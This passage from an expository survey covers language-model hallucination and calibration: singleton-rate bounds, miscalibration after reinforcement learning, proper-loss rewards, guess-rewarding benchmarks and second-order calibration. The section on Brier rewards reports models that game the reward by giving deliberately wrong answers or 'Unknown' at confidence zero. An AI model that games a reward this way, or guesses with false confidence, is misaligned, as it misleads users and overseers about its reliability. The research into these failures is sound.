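Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. With $N=10^8$, the third is 0.0146. The model therefore gives a false date in at least $18.0\% - \delta$ of cases.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound, which shows that the lower bound can't be much improved. Some training method gives a model with $\delta=0$ and an error rate of at most

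$$\text{sr}-\frac{\text{sr}}{\text{number of wrong answers}+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the two bounds are:

| Training examples | Lower bound when $\delta=0$ | Upper bound for the best calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound is uninformative below about 330,000 examples or when questions have few possible answers. At this singleton rate, ten or fewer wrong answers make the second term at least 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate.

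A simple model comes close to these bounds. For people seen in training, it repeats the date it saw, and for everyone else it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, since each date is right for about one in 365 of the unseen people. But they are far from the ground-truth conditional distribution, which gives the correct date a probability of 1. The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for each unseen person, and all of it is grouping loss.

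The model is therefore not overconfident about strangers' birthdays. It makes false statements because it generates text by sampling from its probabilities. In the text, a date sampled with probability 1/365 looks the same as one sampled with probability 0.99.

### Errors from the wrong model class

The bound is uninformative for facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Nearly every country's capital comes up many times, and language models rarely get capitals wrong. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references should also appear many times, since authors and publishers list the same work in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, because a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. A database built from the same training text would not have this problem.

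Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of a misspecified model class with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s. In their example, two prompts are equally common, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind".

Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give them the same continuation probabilities. If it continues with "her mind" with probability $q$ and with "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He". The average error rate over the two prompts is one half for every $q$, and more data can't lower it. Any other continuation would raise it. Training on log loss leads to $q=0.5$, which is calibrated for the same reason as the constant forecast of 0.7 in the barometer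 example.

A model that predicted from the previous eight words would have the pronoun in its input. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $4\times10^{37}$ eight-word sequences, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Enlarging the model class this way replaces the approximation error with estimation error.

The same cause can produce errors about systematic facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. Models from two other companies did no better and sometimes answered 6 or 7. Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, and "DEEPSEEK" may be split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

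This is weaker evidence than the trigram proof. R1's success suggests that V3 was a poor model for the task, but the comparison doesn't show whether V3's model class lacked a good letter counter or training failed to find one. Kalai and colleagues also mention that such questions may be rare in training text. These models were finished assistants, not base models, so the theorem about pretraining doesn't directly explain their errors.

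### Are false statements inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the view that hallucinations are unavoidable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never makes a false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, also says that language models can abstain when uncertain. Some readers took the paper to mean the opposite. The German technology site heise, for instance, covered it under the headline *OpenAI Paper: Hallucinations apparently unavoidable*.

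Abstaining doesn't contradict the theorem because the bound subtracts $\delta$. Suppose that 20% of prompts ask about people whose birthday is not in the training data, and that real text always gives a date. A model that knows all the other birthdays could treat these people in three ways:

| Response for unseen people | False answers, all prompts | $\delta$ | Log loss on unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
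| Draws one of 365 dates at random | 19.9% | 0 | 5.9 nats |
| Gives one arbitrary date with certainty | 19.9% | 0.20 | infinite |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

The model that abstains predicts text badly because it gives zero probability to the date that real text states. The model that guesses therefore has lower log loss. The theorem shows a conflict between predicting text well and producing only true statements, not a limit on what a language model can say.

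Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements. The model that gives one arbitrary date with certainty is just as miscalibrated as the one that abstains, but it makes as many false statements as the calibrated one.

"Calibration" here refers to how often a model produces each response. A reliable system can still judge its own chances of being right accurately. Given a calibrated probability of 1/365 for each date, it could answer "I don't know" because no date is likely. It would be using the probabilities to decide what to say, as a person uses a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Its answers would no longer follow the distribution of real text, but the probabilities behind them would still be calibrated. Changing the model's responses in this way is a task for post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, although common tests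 that reward guessing discourage this change.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text only partly prevents guessing. The analysis by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* already allows for such examples. A calibrated model abstains about as often as "I don't know" appears as an answer in the text. If it is the answer to half of all birthday questions, regardless of the person, the model will abstain for half of the unseen people and guess for the others.

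### How much depends on the assumptions

Several of the assumptions strengthen the result. Real training text contains errors, states the same fact in many ways and changes over time. Kalai and colleagues expect the first two to raise the error rate, so a lower bound that holds without them is more convincing.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when, for example, people eat the same lunch every day, because a model that learns their habits can make correct new statements about them. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but these bounds weaken as the differences in likelihood grow.

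Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the strict assumption that the training data contain only true statements, every false statement is outside the data, so a model with zero innovation never makes one.

Conversely, if true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, nearly every new statement a model generates is false. If there are at least a million times as many unseen statements as true ones, Das and Srivastava's bound implies that, with probability 99%, at least 99.99% of the probability mass the model puts on unseen statements goes to false ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated and for any amount of training data, so more data can help only by leading the model to put less mass on unseen statements. The bound does not apply to abstaining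 if "I don't know" appears in the training text, because it is then not a new statement.

Das and Srivastava also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They then asked human and AI judges whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. However, the test doesn't measure whether a text is true.

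The strict assumption is wrong for systematic facts, because a model that has learned addition can produce correct sums it has never seen. Scientific hypotheses are less predictable than sums but more predictable than birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that each have an intermediate chance of being true. If that chance is between 10% and 50%, a model that draws from the frontier will produce, on average, between one and nine false statements for every true one. The paper proves that the singleton rate then limits both how many true new statements a calibrated model can produce and how few false ones. A model could avoid errors by never saying anything new, but then it would make no discoveries.

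### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with artificial datasets in which they knew every true fact. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the statements repeated.

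The share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) several small Transformers on invented biographies. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. They also made the models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training. This reduced the rate of false statements by about 40% for one of the Transformers, T5-small. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as before the repetition, but ordinary training would have improved it further.

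This is probably because repetition shifts probability from statements the model is uncertain about to a few facts it has learned well. The model then makes fewer false statements partly because it states the same facts more often. The effect also depends on the model and on when the repetition happens. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors but won't necessarily do so.

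Uzunoglu and colleagues used real scientific data to train two larger open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. Both models found more of the new materials as the singleton rate rose, and the same happened in a second task involving edits to DNA sequences.

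A larger variety of elements could have explained this, so they also trained gpt-oss-20b on sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. When they tested the model on unseen materials from the older version of the database, false proposals increased along with correct ones, as the theory predicts.

These results support the theorem only indirectly. Miao and Kearns drew their examples at random, as the Good–Turing estimate requires, but Uzunoglu and colleagues chose examples to reach a given singleton rate, so the rate in their datasets no longer estimates how much of the source is missing. They did find that calibration matters in the way the theory suggests. After one pass through the data, calibration error was about the same at every singleton rate. After three or five passes in the final stage of training, it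 rose with the singleton rate, and additional singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

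## Language model confidence before and after reinforcement learning

The bounds in the previous section apply to base models, whose training on log loss pushes them towards calibration. Post-training often uses a different objective. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If the score isn't based on a proper loss, training no longer pushes the model towards the true probabilities, no matter how good the model class or how large the dataset.

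In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities for the answer letters on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those letters were correct. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of response people prefer.

Later open models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Without the chat format, the post-trained versions still had an average ECE of 0.19, so most of the increase came from post-training itself. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose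 by about five percentage points.

### Confidence in a meaning

An answer letter is a single token, so its probability is easy to obtain. Confidence is harder to measure for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", because the model splits its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and many other ways of giving the same answer. The Apple paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. It grouped responses to mathematics questions by their final answers and used a second language model to group the rest.

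The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 0.7, the largest group's answer is correct 70% of the time. With only 50 samples, chance shifts a confidence of 0.7 by about 0.06, which slightly blurs the reliability diagrams.

The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts that earlier GPT models found difficult). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tested both base and post-trained versions, for a total of six configurations and more than 650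 experiments. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE.

| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | calibrated | calibrated | underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained models | often overconfident | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Accuracy didn't matter either, which fits the idea that a model can be calibrated without knowing the true chances.

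Of three versions of one Mistral model, the one trained on example responses with log loss was still fairly well calibrated. The one then trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and doesn't use a proper loss, was much worse calibrated. This is a single family of models, but it suggests that the change of loss worsens calibration, rather than learning to follow instructions.

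### Why the model has to foresee its answer

Suppose a base model's favoured answer is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of every response that gives that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the expected log loss by 0.023 nats per question. The Apple researchers prove that a model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its log loss. Their result adapts Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on post-processing to whole texts.

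An image classifier could make the adjustment in one extra layer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over many tokens. If the group's probability is to change by a factor $f$ before rescaling, the new probability of each token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token})\,\big(1-(1-f)\,g\big),$$

where $g$ is the chance that the response will end up in the group if it continues with that token.

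For example, suppose the favoured answer is Canberra. A response begins with "Canberra" with probability 0.3 and with "The" with probability 0.7, and four sevenths of the responses that begin with "The" go on to name Canberra, so the total probability of Canberra is 0.7. To lower the total to 0.6, the model has to reduce the probability of starting with "Canberra" to 0.26, raise the probability of starting with "The" to 0.74, and make Canberra less likely after "The".

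It can do this only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't have to know which answer is correct. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but a model reaches its answer to a hard mathematical problem only by working through it. If it could predict that answer at the start, it would gain little from reasoning.

This explains why the model loses calibration when it reasons, but not whether it becomes overconfident or underconfident. The underconfidence on GSM8K comes from the voting. If 60% of the attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, the most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 0.6.

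Only part of this explanation is proved. The researchers prove the link between calibration and the absence of an improving adjustment. They also prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the values of $g$, but not that training would find such a circuit. They assume that pretraining removes every improvement that is easy to learn. They also assume that the test questions resemble the training text, so they wouldn't expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions.

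They tested the explanation directly. For five Qwen base models and all three response styles, they trained a small set of additional weights to output the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities that the original model would produce. The original model was well calibrated where this was easy to learn and usually miscalibrated where it was hard. This agrees with the theory, but the test covered only 15 cases, all on GSM8K. Most of the hard cases also involved step-by-step reasoning, so the test may largely repeat the earlier comparison.

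### Rewarding only correct answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it, A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model that answers A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. All 50 sampled responses then say A, so the confidence is 1 and the model is overconfident by 0.3. Log loss would have led to $q=0.7$. The expected reward here equals one minus the expected absolute error, the improper loss from the first section, so more data would only make the model more certain of A. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps $q$ below 1 but still leaves it above 0.7.

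Always answering A is the best policy for getting correct answers, but the answers then no longer show how uncertain the model is. The model could state a confidence separately, such as "70%", but a reward that depends only on correctness is the same whatever confidence the model states, so nothing in the training keeps that number accurate.

### Adding a proper loss

The remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed the reward $z-(c-z)^2$ in 2025, which is correctness minus the Brier score. For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being correct, its expected value is

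$$p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct. In the example, the model's stated confidence becomes calibrated at 0.7, but it still answers A every time, so the frequency of its answers remains overconfident.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a model can then earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. The table shows the highest expected reward for each choice in the example:

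| Reward | Answer A | Answer B | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |

With twice the Brier score, the model still does best with A. But if its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being correct, like B with 30%, the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

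Tan and colleagues found both failures in practice. When they trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also tried doubling the weight of the Brier score on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness only. Some responses just said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the ordinary Brier weight, accuracy was 63% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones.

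Several other rewards are also highest for the right answer with the right confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on rewards that penalize overconfidence more lightly were generally more overconfident. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while rewarding correctness minus the Brier score produced a well-calibrated model on one of the mathematics datasets. Perfect training would lead to the same confidence under all the proper rewards, so the differences among them come from imperfect training, much as different proper losses led to different logistic curves for the two overlapping groups.

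### How well the remedy works

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for training models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematical problems. Both models were overconfident before this training, and rewarding only correctness made their overconfidence slightly worse. After training with that reward, the larger model had an accuracy of 5% and an ECE of 0.94 on SimpleQA, so its average stated confidence was about 99%.

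Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B on eight mathematical and eight general tests. The last column of the table gives the ECE when each team added its own refinement:

| Model and test | Before | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier score | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
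| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B, mathematics | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B, general questions | 0.469 | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.182 |

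The Brier reward lowered the ECE in every row, but the remaining error was much larger on unfamiliar questions than on mathematics. A proper loss only rewards calibration on the questions used for training. Finlay and colleagues also used their mathematics test to choose which stage of each training run to keep, so the mathematics results probably look somewhat better than they should.

Their refinement is to ask for a confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed, so its natural target is the share of several attempts that do. The second estimates how likely this particular answer is to be correct, so its target is whether it is. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the ECE rose on all three unfamiliar tests for both models, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.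 On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped.

Here too, a forecast with a low ECE can be useless. One of the 30-billion-parameter models, which stated its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics. But in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer had the higher confidence barely more than half the time. The model's confidence was nearly constant, like the forecast of 0.7 for every day in the barometer example.

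### Confidence values that training rarely tries

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on responses the model itself produces, a practical weakness that the refinement by Wang and colleagues addresses. They sampled responses from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Even the wrong answers mostly had one of a few high confidence values.

Suppose the true chance is 0.3 and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The Brier score strongly favours 0.3, but the size of the training update towards a value depends on how often the model states it. The update towards 0.3 is about 25 times smaller than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often, so training moves towards 0.3 very slowly even though the reward is highest there.

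In experiments with the Brier reward, the expected calibration error fell during training, but the model kept using only a few confidence values. It moved between these values to match its average accuracy, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10% lower.

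Wang and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training in which all levels of confidence appear equally often. The target confidence for each response is the average of its own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of 50 attempts at the same question that were correct. This training improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. On general questions, the ECE fell from 0.24–0.48 to 0.17–0.19, which is still large.

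### The same answer from a different speaker

A change to the prompt can lower a model's confidence without retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer, word for word, in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's turn in the other.

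The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was attributed to the user. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". Attributing the answer to the user lowered the average ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The effect varied widely between models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the stated percentage changed by only 1.5 points.

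Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using this as a remedy, by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence. Part of the improvement may come from the design of the test. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence would reduce the error. The base models were still better calibrated.

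### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models works against such remedies. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. This scoring helps explain why post-training does not eliminate the false statements that the singleton bound accounts for in base models.

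Their alternative is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold announced in advance. With $t=0.75$, a mistake loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 75%. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such exams over many thresholds gives a reward under which stating the true chance of being correct is optimal. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, the reward is exactly correctness minus the Brier score.

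Some tests have started to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares language models, includes a test called AA-Omniscience in its overall index. Version 1.1 has 3,000 open questions. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5%. Under these weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest gains from another guess only if it has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

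The firm measures guessing by the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus refusals. This rate doesn't use stated probabilities, so it can't replace a calibration error. A model that guesses every stranger's birthday with a stated confidence of 1/365 has a rate of 100%, but it is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the other 48. Its rate is only 4%, but if it states a confidence of 70% for every answer, it is underconfident by 26 points, because 96% of its answers are right.

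Direct evidence on the calibration of current models is scarce. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration results, although all gave results on dozens of other tests. The GPT-4 report did include them, but the reports for its successors did not.

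One current index does measure calibration, for a narrower type of system. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis covers decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen option, each question in most of its tests scores

$$50\,\big(1+z-(p-z)^2\big),$$

which is Damani and colleagues' reward on a scale from 0 to 100. A wrong answer with a probability of 1 scores 0, and one with a probability near 0 scores almost 50. Assistants that write free text don't output such a list of probabilities, so testers have to ask for a confidence or sample many responses.

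## Detecting what a calibrated model has missed by asking for two answers

A calibrated confidence is the average true chance across all the cases that get the same prediction, so it doesn't show how much the true chances differ among those cases. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for a coin. The coin may be fair, or it may come from a mixed batch in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart. The prediction is calibrated either way, but it is off by 40 percentage points for every coin in the mixed batch.

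In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell these situations apart. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, then measure how much seeing one answer changes the model's prediction of the other.

### Grouping loss and two kinds of uncertainty

What separates the mixed coins from the fair coin is grouping loss. Let $c(x)$ be the actual frequency of outcome 1 among all inputs that get the same forecast as $x$. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is then

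$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The three parts are 0, 0 and 0.25 for the fair coin, and 0, 0.16 and 0.09 for the mixed coins. Both total 0.25, so neither the loss nor a reliability diagram shows any difference.

A model can lower its grouping loss while raising its calibration error. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, give a small example with decision trees, using squared error summed over both outcomes. A tree that puts all inputs in one group has no calibration error, a grouping loss of 0.15 and a total loss of 0.50. Splitting the inputs once cuts the grouping loss to 0.025 and adds only 0.005 of calibration error, for a total of 0.38. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains training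 examples of only one outcome, the calibration error rises to 0.29 and the total to 0.75. The grouping loss also rises, to 0.12, because every forecast is now 0 or 1, which leaves only two groups.

The noise is often called aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for dice, and ignorance of the true chances is called epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters when someone can gather more information. A gambler should pay to have one of the mixed coins examined before betting on it, but would learn nothing from having the fair coin examined.

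Grouping loss is easier to prove than to rule out. If the frequency of the outcome in some recognisable subgroup differs from the forecast, as it did on days after rain for the forecaster who always said 0.5, the model has missed something. Finding no such subgroup proves little, because we may not have tried the right one.

### Why one outcome per input is not enough

Ordinary training data contain one outcome for each input. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that such data can't show how close a forecast is to the true chance unless we assume something about the true chances.

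Suppose a method gives each new input an interval that contains its true chance at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. If inputs never repeat exactly, the interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If every true chance is 0.5, the intervals must therefore have an average length of at least 0.95. A method that ignores the data can match this minimum by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty interval in the rest. If every true chance is between 0.1 and 0.9, the average length must be at least 0.75. Both minimums hold for any number of examples.

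The proof compares two worlds. In the first, each outcome is a new flip of a fair coin, whatever the input. The second has a fixed list of a billion inputs drawn from the first, each recorded with the result of one flip. All data in the second world come from this list, so the true probability of an outcome given its input is always 0 or 1.

With 1,000 examples, the chance that any input from the list comes up twice is less than 1 in 1,000, and a longer list makes that chance as small as we like. If no input repeats, the data look exactly as they would in the first world. A method that works in every world must include the recorded answer in its interval 95% of the time in the second world. Since the data don't show which world they came from, the method must include 0 or 1 just as often in the first.

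Assumptions can rule out the second world. For example, if we assume that similar inputs have similar chances, we can estimate an input's chance from the outcomes of neighbouring inputs. But the estimate is only as good as the assumption, which the data can't confirm.

The guarantees for recalibration concern the average chance among all inputs with the same output, so Barber's theorem doesn't contradict them. That average is easy to estimate because many examples share the same output.

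### Standard estimates and a rapidly varying curve

Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty rely on such assumptions. An ensemble uses the disagreement between separately trained networks as a measure of ignorance. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that starts with a prior over curves, usually favouring smooth ones, and measures the spread of the curves that remain plausible given the data. An evidential network outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability, and is trained with a penalty for unjustified certainty.

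Johnson and colleagues tested all three on a problem with one input, where the true chance is known. They drew 25,000 inputs from a standard normal distribution and sampled two outcomes for each. The true chance varies in waves about 0.05 wide near $x=0$ and about 0.7 wide near $x=2$. Near $x=0$ it swings between 0.40 and 0.99, so a model that smooths over the waves predicts about 0.70 there and is typically off by about 0.2.

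The ensemble and the Gaussian process both missed the narrow waves, and their uncertainty estimates there were low. The eight networks in the ensemble had the same design and the same data, so their predictions were wrong in the same way and differed little. The Gaussian process's prior favoured curves much smoother than the true one. As with Bayesian regression under the wrong noise assumption, more data narrowed the posterior around a wrong answer.

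Johnson and colleagues chose that prior's smoothness to make the failure easy to see. A prior that allowed faster changes fitted better, though still imperfectly, and a standard Bayesian comparison of priors might have led them to it. But the reported uncertainty alone did not show that the first prior was wrong.

The evidential network reported high uncertainty near $x=2$, even though it fitted the true chance well there. Its uncertainty depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, and none of the strengths that Johnson and colleagues tried made the uncertainty show where the fit was bad.

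All of these models were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so a reliability diagram would not have revealed the errors near zero.

### Predicting pairs

A second outcome for the same input removes the obstacle in Barber's proof because it lets us distinguish flips of a fair coin, which disagree half the time, from answers copied from the list, which never disagree.

Johnson and colleagues therefore collect two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, for each input and train a model to predict both, with the log loss

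$$-\log p(y_1,y_2\mid x).$$

A language model can do this by writing the two answers one after the other, so that its prediction of the second can use the first. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student copying from a neighbour, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

For the mixed coins, the model first gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the probability that the coin is one of those that favour heads is 0.9. The chance of a second head is then $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82$. For a fair coin, the chance of a second head stays at 0.5.

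The size of this change gives the variance of the true chances around the forecast. Consider all inputs for which the model makes the same pair of predictions. The two answers are independent once the input is fixed, so the chance that both are $y$ is $p^*(y)^2$ for a single input. A calibrated pair predictor gives the average of this over the group, and its prediction for one answer is the average of $p^*(y)$. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

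$$V(y)=p(y,y)-p(y)^2=p(y)\,\big(p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big),$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer when the first was also $y$. The mixed coins give $0.5\,(0.82-0.5)=0.16$, which is exactly their grouping loss. The fair coin gives $0.5\,(0.5-0.5)=0$.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, in every such group, its forecast equals the average of the true chances and its stated variance equals their variance. With more than two outcomes, the definition also covers how the chances of different outcomes vary together. They prove that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its predictions for pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Anything that improves ordinary calibration, including a proper loss, can therefore improve second-order calibration when applied to pairs.

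In the test with one input, a network trained this way also missed the narrow waves, but its estimated uncertainty matched its actual error, unlike that of the other methods. It was overconfident and no more informative than the other methods outside the range of the data, beyond about $x=3$.

### Bounds on errors and false answers

If the pair predictions are calibrated, the average squared distance between forecast and true chance equals the average stated variance $V$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true chance lies within $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ of the forecast for at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of inputs. For example, if a model predicts 50% heads with a variance of 0.0001, at least 95% of such coins have a true chance within 0.045 of one half. For the mixed coins, the same formula gives a distance greater than 1, which doesn't rule out any true chance.

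With a large number of possible answers, users often care less about the exact chance of an answer than about whether it could be right at all. Johnson and colleagues define a confidence for this purpose:

$$C(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)}.$$

Call an answer false if its true chance is zero, which means that the people or process supplying the answers would never give it. The share of false answers among those a model gives is at most one minus their average confidence. To see why, let $Z$ be the true chance of $y$ for a random input from the group. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]^2\le\mathbb{E}[Z^2]\cdot\mathbb{P}(Z>0)$, so

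$$\mathbb{P}(Z>0)\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]^2}{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}=\frac{p(y)^2}{p(y,y)}=C(y).$$

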